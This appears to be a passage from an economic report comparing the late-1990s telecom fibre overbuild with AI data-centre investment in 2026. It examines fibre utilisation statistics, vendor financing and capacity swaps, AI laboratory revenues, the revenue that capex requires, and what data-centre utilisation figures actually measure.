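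Odlyzko found the same pattern on a Swiss academic network. Between 1996 and 2001, traffic on its link from the United States grew 88% a year and capacity grew 165% a year, so the share of capacity in use fell. Users benefited from faster responses, but a commercial carrier that had borrowed to build such a link would still have needed someone to pay for the unused capacity.

Each carrier had sensible reasons for laying more fibre than it needed. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) explains that most of the cost lies in buying rights of way and digging, so it made sense to put up to 432 strands in a cable while the trench was open. But about 40 companies had built internet backbones, many between the same cities. AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WorldCom had laid nearly three-quarters of US long-haul fibre by the end of 1996, but Channel Futures' *Identity Crisis* forecast that their share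 would be only 30% by the end of 1999, after new carriers such as Qwest and Level 3 entered the market. Even if every carrier planned for a reasonable share of a growing market, their combined plans could add up to several times that market.

### What the figures for unused fibre counted

Common claims that carriers were using only 3% or 5% of their fibre after the crash are hard to compare because they measure different things. A fibre is "lit" when a carrier has attached equipment to it and "dark" when it hasn't. A lit fibre may have only a few of its possible channels switched on, and those channels may carry little traffic.

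Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) traces the 3% figure to a March 2001 report in which Merrill Lynch estimated the average share of available US capacity that carried traffic. Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) suggests that the 5% figure for lit fibre seemed more credible because it was close to 3%, although Merrill Lynch had estimated that 35% of fibre was lit. The research firm TeleChoice estimated that about 20% was lit in December 2001, according to Channel Futures (2001).

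| Share | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | Installed US fibre in use (TeleGeography, 2002) | Dreazen |
| 3% | Average share of available capacity carrying traffic (Merrill Lynch, 2001) | Lightwave |
| 10.7% | The same, now including backup capacity (Merrill Lynch, 2002) | Hardy |
| 20% | US fibre that was lit (TeleChoice, 2001) | Channel Futures |
| 35% | Carriers' fibre that was lit (Merrill Lynch) | Hardy |
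| 5–15% | Internet traffic as a share of fully equipped backbone capacity (RHK, about 2002) | Laser Focus World |
| About 1% | Channels lit, out of all possible channels (TeleGeography, about 2003) | Laser Focus World |

The 1% is the product of two estimates by TeleGeography, a research firm, that carriers were using 10% of their fibres and had lit 10% of the channels on those fibres. The firm's 2.7% therefore looks more like a share of potential capacity than of strands, although Dreazen describes it as fibre in use. Later writers have changed the figures further. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?* applies the 2.7% only to fibre from the preceding few years, and ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* reports that 95% of the fibre was dark in 2001.

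Low average use was also normal, because carriers build for their busiest moments and keep backup links. Historically, the average had been about 15% of capacity. In 2002 the fibre maker OFS Fitel took Merrill Lynch's figure of 10.7% for average use and estimated that peak traffic was ten times as high. That put peak demand at 107% of capacity, and the company predicted a shortage by the following winter. The president of the industry's trade association warned that some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. Merrill Lynch thought that peaks were only five or six times the average, which put peak use at around 60% of capacity.

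OFS Fitel sold fibre, and the shortage it predicted did not happen. Still, its argument shows that utilisation alone could not settle the question even after the crash, because the answer depended on a peak ratio that nobody could measure for the whole country.

### Loans and swaps that counted as sales

Suppliers' sales figures looked like independent evidence of demand, but some suppliers were lending their customers the money to buy. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telecom equipment, both did this, which is called vendor financing. It can work as follows:

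- A new carrier with few customers wants $100 million of equipment and can't borrow that much from banks.
- The equipment maker lends it the $100 million.
- The carrier uses the loan to buy the equipment, so the money goes straight back to the maker.
- The maker books $100 million in sales immediately and lists the loan as an asset that the carrier will repay.

When an equipment maker lends a carrier the money to buy its equipment, the deal is an ordinary sale on credit if the carrier finds enough customers to repay the loan. If the carrier fails, the maker has in effect given the equipment away, but its accounts may not show the loss until years later, and in the meantime investors see rising sales. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier that served businesses by wireless links, and Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

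Carriers also traded capacity with each other. Suppose carrier A sells carrier B the right to use spare capacity between New York and Chicago for twenty years for $100 million, and B sells A a similar right between Seattle and Los Angeles for the same price. The payments cancel out, but if A books the whole sale at once, it reports $100 million of revenue. It treats the capacity it bought as a long-lived asset and spreads the cost over twenty years, at $5 million a year. A's first-year profit therefore rises by $95 million, before counting what the sold capacity cost to build, and B can report the same gain.

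Together the two carriers have reported $200 million in revenue and $200 million in capital spending without serving any new customers. So a swap can inflate both the spending and the revenue that seems to justify it.

Some swaps did have a business purpose. Lightwave's *Dark fiber market moves into metropolitan networking* describes a March 2000 fibre swap between Williams Communications and the Swedish carrier Telia. Such a deal can let a European company enter the American market without building its own network. The case for a swap is much weaker if both carriers already have plenty of capacity on similar routes.

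Global Crossing and Qwest traded capacity with each other and with other carriers. Qwest booked the revenue from these sales immediately. Global Crossing spread it over the life of the contract in its official accounts, but counted the payments up front in "cash revenue", a measure it promoted to investors. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Qwest with fraudulently recognising more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, largely from one-off sales of capacity and equipment.

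WorldCom's fraud was simpler. Carriers pay fees to use each other's lines, and these fees are a running cost. WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of them as capital spending so that it could spread the cost over many years and report profits it had not earned. In 2002, Dreazen put the company's accounting irregularities at more than $7.4 billion, and the total later rose to about $11 billion. Because the fees inflated WorldCom's reported capex, that figure was a misleading sign of confidence in future demand.

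Loans, swaps and fraud made the boom look healthier and probably made it last longer, but it could have happened without them. Most of the fibre was real, and carriers that believed the traffic claim would have had reason to build it even if all the accounts had been honest.

### The collapse and the later use of the fibre

Carriers with parallel networks had little to compete on except price. In January 2001, HispanicAd's *Bandwidth Glut Looming For Telecom Industry* reported that major carriers were negotiating cuts of 47% to 72% on backbone contracts. Dreazen reports that prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the next two years, while Light Reading cites a TeleGeography study that found long-haul lease prices fell by a total of 70% over two years. Prices would end up at 12% of their starting level by Dreazen's figures and 30% by TeleGeography's.

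Prices fell about as fast as traffic grew. If traffic doubles each year and prices fall 45% a year, roughly the slower rate of decline, revenue rises by only 10%. If prices fall 65%, revenue shrinks by 30%. The carriers had borrowed expecting revenue to grow many times over. *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written as the shakeout spread to equipment makers, puts telecom companies' debts at $650 billion, with $14 billion of bonds already in default that year.

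Communications of the ACM counts more than 60 telecom bankruptcies by 2002, among them Global Crossing and WorldCom. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Among suppliers, the component maker JDS Uniphase lost $56 billion in one year, and Corning, the largest fibre maker, laid off 12,000 workers, as Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported.

The fibre was still there. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) described internet phone calls beginning to use some of it. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) says that much of the fibre sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming helped to absorb the surplus in the early 2010s. By 2011 companies were installing more new fibre in the United States than in any year since 2000. People who predicted that the internet would need huge amounts of capacity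 were therefore right, but the demand came about ten years too late for most of the original investors.

### How large was the boom compared with AI spending?

By Wachter and Wachter's figures, capex by the five big AI spenders was 1.2% of US output in 2025, slightly below the telecom peak of 1.5%, and will be 3.4% in 2027. These AI ratios divide the companies' worldwide capex by US output alone, so they somewhat overstate the burden on the American economy. They also leave out the smaller AI cloud companies and therefore understate total AI spending.

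The Jefferies ratio that NDTV Profit reports covers all investment in software and information processing, most of which would exist without either boom. By this measure, the present peak is only about a fifth higher than the 2000 peak, while Wachter and Wachter's 2026 figure is 60% above the telecom peak.

Estimates for the fibre alone are lower and less consistent. IEEE ComSoc gives over $100 billion and also "around 1% of U.S. GDP over half a decade". These figures match only if the total over the whole period was 1% of a single year's output. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites Odlyzko's estimate that companies wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere. ISE Magazine and Alderson put the cost of the fibre networks at up to $2 trillion. That would be about 4% of US output every year from 1995 to 2000, well above the peak Wachter and Wachter give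 for the whole telecom boom, so it is probably far too high for fibre alone.

### What a careful observer could have known in 1999

Traffic was the best evidence of whether demand was real. Coffman and Odlyzko had worked out by early 1998 that growth had fallen back to about a doubling a year, and several academic networks published their statistics. Even without these, arithmetic would have shown that traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the main US backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for four years would have multiplied that by 65,536, to nearly a million terabytes a month by the end of 1998. The Commerce Department had counted just over 100 million internet users a year earlier. Each of them would have needed to receive about 30 kilobits per second, day and night, but most had modems with a top speed of 28 kilobits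 per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implied more than tenfold growth in a year, so a measured doubling over a year was almost enough to rule it out. Equipment orders were much weaker evidence, because carriers were placing them in the belief that the claim was true. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers and by then a WorldCom executive, defended the figure as an honest description of the demand WorldCom saw from internet providers. He may have been right, but the providers had heard the claim too, so their demand may also have been based on it.

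Cash flow would have raised doubts but not proved anything. A co-founder of Level 3 told IEEE ComSoc's source that the company was spending about $110 million a week on its network, or $5.7 billion a year. That is more than three times the $1.6 billion that WorldCom earned from business internet connections in 1999. A young company with a good plan can reasonably spend more than it earns, but it then depends on investors, and here the investors were relying on the same traffic claim as the managers.

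Customers' solvency mattered for the same reason. Some of the traffic came from internet start-ups that were spending investors' money, and many of them disappeared in the crash. At some established companies, data traffic that had nearly doubled every year slowed to doubling every 18 or 24 months once managers had to justify the cost. So part of the demand had depended on the boom. To see this, an observer would have needed to know who was buying capacity and whether they could keep paying, but carriers kept much of that information private.

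Price data would have been less useful in 1999, because the clearest evidence of a collapse comes from 2001 and 2002. Falling prices are also ambiguous when technology is making each unit cheaper to supply. The engineers who answered Odlyzko recalled a real shortage in 1997, when equipment makers and local phone companies couldn't keep up with the traffic, which held back growth for a while. Carriers then added a lot of capacity in 1997 and 1998, which made the claim of explosive growth more believable just as it stopped being true.

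A careful observer in 1999 could therefore have known that the traffic claim was false. Predicting when the boom would end or which companies would survive would have been much harder. Someone who doubted the claim could still have expected the internet to keep growing quickly, since traffic that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chips, the expensive part of an AI data centre, wear out or become outdated much sooner than fibre. Engineers design fibre to last 25 or 30 years, while analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc expect most AI chips to be useful for three to five. At the 25% annual depreciation in Wachter and Wachter's model, equipment keeps only about 6% of its value after ten years. If demand for AI computing arrives a decade late, as it did for much of the fibre, today's chips will be almost worthless, although the buildings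 and power connections may still be useful.

Alderson argues that chips will hold their value better than this because their efficiency is improving more slowly. But he also says that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a new chip does nearly four times as much work per unit of electricity as a four-year-old one, so owners short of power have good reason to replace old chips. Telecom equipment could become outdated quickly too. Operators shut down the first transatlantic fibre cable in 2002, after about fourteen years, because a single channel on a newer cable could carry many times its whole capacity.

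AI capacity is also reported to be scarce, whereas most of the fibre went unused. Alderson says that AI data centres are running at very high utilisation and that one large cloud company still has trouble at peak times. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, because spare fibre was cheap to add once the trench was open, so much of it would have gone unused even if demand had met expectations. Chips are too expensive to buy as spares, so idle chips would be a much worse sign than idle fibre. The telecom boom also began with a shortage, and AI capacity isn't scarce everywhere. Fierce Network cites 2025 reports that China was using only 20–30% of its AI computing capacity.

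An AI laboratory can use spare chips to run more of its own experiments, whereas a fibre carrier needed other people's traffic to fill its network. Fully used data centres are therefore weaker evidence of paying customers than fully used fibre would have been.

Unlike most of the new fibre carriers, today's largest builders have profitable businesses that can cover losses from their mistakes. That makes them less likely to go bankrupt, but it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. Their cash is also limited. NDTV Profit reports negative cash flow of $35 billion at Amazon and $9 billion at Alphabet in September 2026.

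It is less clear whether AI has an equivalent of multiplexing, which let carriers get far more capacity out of fibre they already owned. Chip efficiency is improving much more slowly than fibre capacity did in the 1990s. But better software can get more out of existing chips, and Alderson considers an efficiency breakthrough in models or chips the biggest risk to his argument. Cheaper AI might, however, attract enough new users to keep the chips in use. Cheaper bandwidth eventually filled the fibre, but too slowly to save the carriers.

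The fibre boom also had no counterpart to research automation. Laying more fibre did not help anyone invent better fibre, so there was no takeoff for observers to miss. We can learn from the episode how a false alarm can look at the time, but not how different a real takeoff would look.

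## What does revenue prove about the demand for computing?

Most of the new fibre carriers failed because customers never paid enough to cover the cost of the networks. AI laboratories already have a lot of paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. That makes it hard to argue that speculation alone drives the spending on computing. But the data centres built since 2024 will have to earn several times as much to pay for themselves. The revenue also doesn't prove that AI systems are doing research, because ordinary customers could account for all of it.

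### What the laboratories and cloud companies earn

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented, because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 18 November (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) gives the annual revenue from the prospectus: $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. These figures should be audited, because US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus. The 2026 figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

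Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still very fast. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and high prices, and on $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

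The prospectus also shows a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94 billion of this to an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes count as debt, and their value rose as the company became more valuable. No cash left the company, and the charge is unrelated to what customers pay.

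OpenAI has published no prospectus and has put off its listing until 2027. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites an unnamed person for the third-quarter figure, which is almost 50% higher than the second quarter's. OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If these figures are right, OpenAI's adjusted operating costs were roughly $21 billion.

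Many reports give a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, although its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was only $40 billion. Both figures can be right, because when a company grows this fast, its revenue in the latest month is well above the quarter's monthly average.

OpenAI had earlier indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cites an unnamed person who attributes most of the gap between the two figures to an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue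 and the fee as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales and, according to Reuters, doesn't count others at all.

Reuters estimates that Anthropic's partners keep about 16% of what they sell. A fee of that size couldn't explain OpenAI's $20 billion gap, because adding it back to every sale would add only about $10 billion to the $50 billion. OpenAI must therefore be leaving out much more than fees. Ranking the two laboratories by revenue, or adding their revenues together, could involve an error of about $20 billion.

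The cloud companies' public revenue figures are less useful here because they combine AI with older services such as web hosting and databases. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues thought these older services probably still made up most of cloud revenue. Some of the AI revenue also comes from AI laboratories that pay for computing with investors' money.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
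|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus, which auditors must check |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Anthropic's prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed people |
| OpenAI run rate, September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | An unnamed person |
| Growth in Google's cloud revenue, third quarter | 103% | Alphabet's quarterly results |
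| Growth in Azure's revenue, third quarter | 48% | Microsoft's quarterly results |

### How one dollar becomes two

It is tempting to add up the revenue of every company in the AI business and set the total against capex. This counts the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays for an AI tool that reads contracts:

- The law firm pays $100 to the company that makes the tool.
- The tool's maker pays $50 to a laboratory for the use of its model.
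- The laboratory pays $30 to a cloud company for computing.
- The cloud company spends $20 on chips.

The four sellers report $200 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from outside the AI industry. Counting only what the law firm paid gives the correct $100. So does adding up what each company keeps after paying its supplier: $50 for the tool's maker, $20 for the laboratory, $10 for the cloud company and $20 for the chip maker.

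*Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, in Hindustan Times, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud companies, up from 11% in 2023. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon collects the money, passes most of it to Anthropic, and then gets some of it back as rent for the computers that run Claude. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in those six months, and most of this will also appear as revenue at the companies it rents from.

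It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its partners. Its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase equals about 17% of its total revenue for the half-year, but 35% of its revenue from sales through cloud providers, so Reuters' 16% may be a share of all revenue. If fees were the same 17% of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic kept about $14 billion of its $17 billion.

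Chip sales are the least useful figure to compare with capex, because a hyperscaler's payments to Nvidia are part of its capex. The comparison mostly counts the same money twice. Record chip sales show that companies are building data centres, which is not in dispute.

It is often hard to identify the outside customers at the other end of the chain. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers made up roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent about $8.3 billion in total, an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic doesn't name them, but few companies outside the technology industry would spend that much on AI models. If some of them resell Claude inside their own products, adding their revenue to Anthropic's would count some of the money twice. If some are start-ups funded by venture capital, part of Anthropic's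 revenue is investors' money, much as investors' money paid for internet start-ups' traffic during the telecom boom.

Laboratory revenue also excludes some real demand, such as the extra advertising revenue that Meta attributes to AI and any similar gains Google makes from using AI in its search engine. No published figure includes all the money that outside customers pay because of AI, so the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a rough lower estimate.

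### How much revenue the spending requires

Take $700 billion of capex, slightly less than the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Suppose that 60% of it buys chips and other equipment that last five years, and 40% pays for buildings and power connections that last twenty. Investors want a return of 10% a year, and electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue. The revenue needed each year is then as follows:

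- Replacing the equipment costs $420 billion over five years, or $84 billion a year.
- Replacing the buildings costs $280 billion over twenty years, or $14 billion a year.
- A 10% return on $700 billion is $70 billion a year.
- Together these come to $168 billion, which has to fit into the 60% of revenue left after running costs. Dividing by 0.6 gives $280 billion.

If the chips last only three years, replacing them costs $140 billion a year and the required revenue rises to about $373 billion. The required revenue therefore depends heavily on chip life, and nobody has yet run chips like these at this scale long enough to measure it.

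This calculation slightly overstates the required return, because it applies 10% to the full $700 billion every year, even after the owner has recovered part of the money. The last column below repeats the calculation with equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, where the borrower pays interest only on the outstanding balance.

| Life of the chips | Revenue needed a year (simple sum) | Revenue needed a year (repaid like a mortgage) |
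|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $373 billion | $336 billion |
| 4 years | $315 billion | $276 billion |
| 5 years | $280 billion | $239 billion |
| 6 years | $257 billion | $216 billion |

A chip can also keep working long after it has stopped earning much, because competition from more efficient chips forces its owner to charge less for its use. If a chip's revenue falls by 25% a year over a five-year life, its first-year revenue must be 64% above the five-year average to reach that average. An owner who expects level revenue for five years could therefore be in financial trouble by the third year, even if every chip is still running.

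The combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic comes to about $108 billion annualized. Even if the laboratories spent all of it on computing, it would cover less than 40% of the $280 billion. Revenue from AI products at Google, Microsoft and others would narrow the gap by an unknown amount, as would the extra advertising revenue.

But much of the capacity that companies paid for in 2026 isn't running yet, so it is too early to expect it to earn money. If the two laboratories' combined revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $280 billion a year in the second quarter of 2027. At 15% a quarter, it would pass that level a year later. Neither date seems absurdly late for a return on a single year's capex.

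The companies keep spending, so the revenue they need keeps rising. On these assumptions, each dollar of capex requires 40 cents of revenue a year. The five largest spenders will have spent about $1.4 trillion on capex from 2024 to 2026, which would require about $560 billion of revenue a year. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 would add another $436 billion to that annual requirement. These figures are too high because some of this capex has nothing to do with AI, but revenue clearly has to keep growing very fast for several years.

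Other estimates of the gap between AI revenue and what the spending requires differ widely, partly because they measure different things. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital arrived at a much-quoted $600 billion in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He doubled Nvidia's expected yearly chip sales to allow for buildings and power, then doubled the result to give the companies that sell AI a gross margin of 50%. For the $420 billion of equipment in the example above, the same rule gives $1.68 trillion in revenue needed over the equipment's whole life. Spread over five years, that is $336 billion a year, which is the figure to compare with $280 billion.

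Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. At the third-quarter pace, the same deals cost only about 1.5 times revenue, so this kind of estimate can go out of date within three months.

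Carpinelli and colleagues are much more optimistic. They find that new data centres pay for themselves quickly, based on the prices at which cloud companies rent out chips and the high utilisation of existing data centres. This can be true for a data centre's owner without being true for the industry, because a laboratory that loses money can still pay its rent on time as long as investors keep funding it, and the cloud company will record a good return. Whether AI breaks even depends on which part of the supply chain is measured, and only money from outside customers can support the whole chain in the long run.

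Prices will matter as much as the number of customers. When bandwidth became cheap, the fibre carriers' traffic kept growing but their revenue did not. AI laboratories are also cutting prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain very little of the slowdown from 144%. They haven't eliminated its margins either. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and had $16.3 billion in revenue, so its sales probably don't depend on charging less than the computing costs.

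### Do the customers gain anything?

Customers who pay for AI presumably expect to benefit from it, but whole industries can buy something that disappoints them. The best sign that customers are satisfied is that they buy more after using a product for a while. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that businesses already paying for Claude a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. According to Rijo, more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past year, and around 250 had spent over $10 million.

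Muppidi and Hirsch observe that many of these customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. This makes the revenue less secure but better evidence of present demand, since customers who could leave have mostly stayed and bought more. They may still be wrong about the benefits. A manager who fears falling behind can raise the AI budget ninefold before anyone has checked whether the spending saves money.

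Broader evidence of gains is weaker. The US Census Bureau's surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it saves millions or only drafts a few emails. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting an effect on profits was flat. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased the amount of code programmers write by far more than the amount of software they release. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build can delay a release no matter how quickly the code is written. AI companies are paid for the code even if the release is delayed, so their revenue can far exceed what their customers gain.

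If the gains were very large, they should eventually appear in national statistics. The Transformation Tracker, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, looks for them there. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus asked whether information technology might push economic growth past a point after which it keeps speeding up. The tracker follows twelve indicators for signs of such explosive growth. On 1 July 2026 it rated them as follows:

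| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
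| Contradictory evidence | None |

To grade an indicator, the Stanford researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They use the size of the ups and downs around this trend to simulate many paths the indicator might have taken afterwards, and compare its actual average over the past year with the simulated averages. An average higher than at least 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th percentile as contradictory.

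However, the simulations hold each indicator flat from its 2010 level instead of continuing its earlier trend, because the researchers want to count a persistent rise as evidence. An indicator can therefore be rated "strong" just because it has kept rising since long before ChatGPT. The two indicators rated "strong" are capital's share of income and the software and R&D share, and the researchers' own notes describe both as continuing their historical upward trends. Neither shows that anything changed when AI spending surged.

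Even with no change since 2010, chance alone would put about 20% of the twelve indicators, or between two and three, in the mild or strong categories. Six actually fall there. But the indicators overlap, and three of those six measure the makeup of companies' assets, which shifts when companies buy more computers and software. A surge in AI investment could therefore improve the tracker's readings even if the investment turned out to be a mistake. The Stanford researchers left out another of Nordhaus's indicators, the ratio of capital to output, partly because some kinds of capital might pile up before automation raises output much.

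Output growth and both measures of productivity growth would best show whether customers gain, and all three are neutral. The researchers conclude that no decisive evidence of transformation exists so far. This is to be expected when the industry's two leading laboratories earn about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of one percent of US output. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the gain would be about 1% of output, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations if spread over several years.

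### What revenue leaves open

To use invented numbers again, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that speculation is the main cause of the spending on computing, a 50% chance that ordinary customer demand is, and a 20% chance that realised research automation is. Revenue this high might have a 5% chance of occurring if speculation is the main cause, and a 60% chance if either of the others is. After seeing it, the observer should lower the probability of speculation to about 3% and raise that of ordinary demand to about 69% and that of research automation to about 28%.

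Automation becomes more likely here only because speculation becomes less likely. Ordinary demand is 2.5 times as likely as automation both before and after the observer sees the revenue.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how much computing customers use. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but the cost of serving customers was only 2.3 times as high. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing. Most of the rest went on training, research and running Claude internally. Customers' payments can fund this work, but Anthropic could in principle do less of it and still answer all their current requests.

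A laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between customers and research. Anthropic says it has more demand than it has computing to serve. In the first half of the year, each dollar it spent on computing for customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Moving a tenth of its customer computing to researchers would have cost it about $1.6 billion in revenue, assuming the lost requests were of average value. Research, training and internal use would have gained only about 4% more computing.

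Most companies would do badly by giving up sales to free computing for research, but a laboratory whose AI systems had become very good at research might do it. It might also keep its best system to itself so that competitors couldn't use it. In either case, its revenue would grow more slowly than that of a rival with no such system. But a takeoff could also raise revenue, if the research soon led to better products. An outsider therefore can't learn much from revenue growth about whether a takeoff has begun.

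Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which could reflect weaker demand, competition from OpenAI, a shortage of chips or a decision to use more of them for research. The prospectus that reported the slowdown also contained a new warning, quoted by Rijo, that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That is the company's own judgement about its research, and investors would have had no reason to suspect it from the revenue alone.

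## Do full data centres and rising rental prices rule out overbuilding?

Full data centres and rising rental prices don't rule out overbuilding, although both would be surprising if companies had already built far more capacity than anyone wanted. Owners of AI data centres say their machines are full, and the price of renting an AI chip rose for most of 2026. But a customer can rent a chip and leave it idle, and rental prices can stay high while thousands of other chips sit in storage waiting for electricity.

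### What "95% used" can mean

Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, and people measure it at different points between a chip's delivery and the calculations it performs. For example, a company might buy 100,000 chips for a data centre that has enough power for 80,000, leaving the other 20,000 in a warehouse. Customers rent 76,000 of the powered chips. On average, 60,800 of those are running a job at any moment, while the rest wait for someone to start the next experiment or fix a fault. The busy chips run at 40% of their theoretical peak calculations per second, so together they do as much as 24,320 chips running at that peak.

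| Measure | Chips | Share of delivered chips | Share of powered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100,000 | 100% | – |
| Powered | 80,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Rented | 76,000 | 76% | 95% |
| Running a job | 60,800 | 61% | 76% |
| Equivalent at peak arithmetic | 24,320 | 24% | 30% |

The owner can tell investors that the data centre is 95% used, since customers rent 95% of the powered chips. An engineer could also correctly say it is 30% used, because the powered chips do only 30% of the arithmetic they could.

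A chip running well below its peak arithmetic speed can't necessarily take on more work. *ShuntServe* (2026), a paper on running language models cheaply, lists Nvidia's H100 chip as able to do 989 trillion calculations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. The chip therefore has to do about 295 calculations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A language model answering a single request does only about one per byte, because it rereads all its internal numbers for every token. Operators raise this number by answering many requests at once, but each request takes up memory, which limits how many fit.

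Rental income doesn't show whether chips are busy either, because customers on long contracts generally pay for idle hours too. Most of the market for GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) consists of contracts for six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *Agora* (2025) surveyed ten cloud companies and found that the most detailed billing, such as charging by the second, was concentrated in offers that customers can easily start and stop.

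Widely circulated claims that AI data centres run at about 80% utilisation deserve little weight unless someone specifies what was measured and who measured it. In the invented data centre, 80% is both the share of delivered chips with power and the share of rented chips running a job. Alderson reports very high utilisation but gives no number. According to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, Colette Kress of Nvidia told investors in November that all the Nvidia computing at hyperscalers and neoclouds was running at full capacity. She didn't define "full capacity", and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the chips.

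People who tried to rent chips found them scarce. For six days in March 2026, *ShuntServe* tracked spot capacity in one of Amazon's cloud regions. Spot capacity is spare computing that a cloud company rents out at a discount and can take back at any time. Enough H100s to run a very large model were available 28.64% of the time, and Nvidia's newer B200 was never available. This is independent evidence of a shortage, although Amazon could have kept some idle chips in reserve.

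### Reading price and quantity together

Utilisation figures are easier to interpret alongside rents and the number of chips in use. The basic economics is as follows, if only one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Rental price | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises | Up | Up |
| Supply rises | Down | Up |
| Demand falls | Down | Down |
| Supply falls | Up | Down |

A glut occurs when supply rises so much that rents fall below what owners need to cover their costs. Growth in the number of chips is not evidence against a glut, because rising demand and rising supply both increase that number. If rents also rise, demand must have grown faster than supply.

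The quantity has certainly grown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by a research institute, worldwide AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. The estimate relies on chip sales, so it includes chips that have no power yet. If ε is the percentage by which use falls when rents rise 1%, then approximately

growth in demand = growth in use × (growth in rents)^ε.

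If use grew 2.6-fold while rents rose 35%, customers would want 3.5 times as much computing as before at unchanged rents with ε = 1, or about 3 times as much with ε = 0.5.

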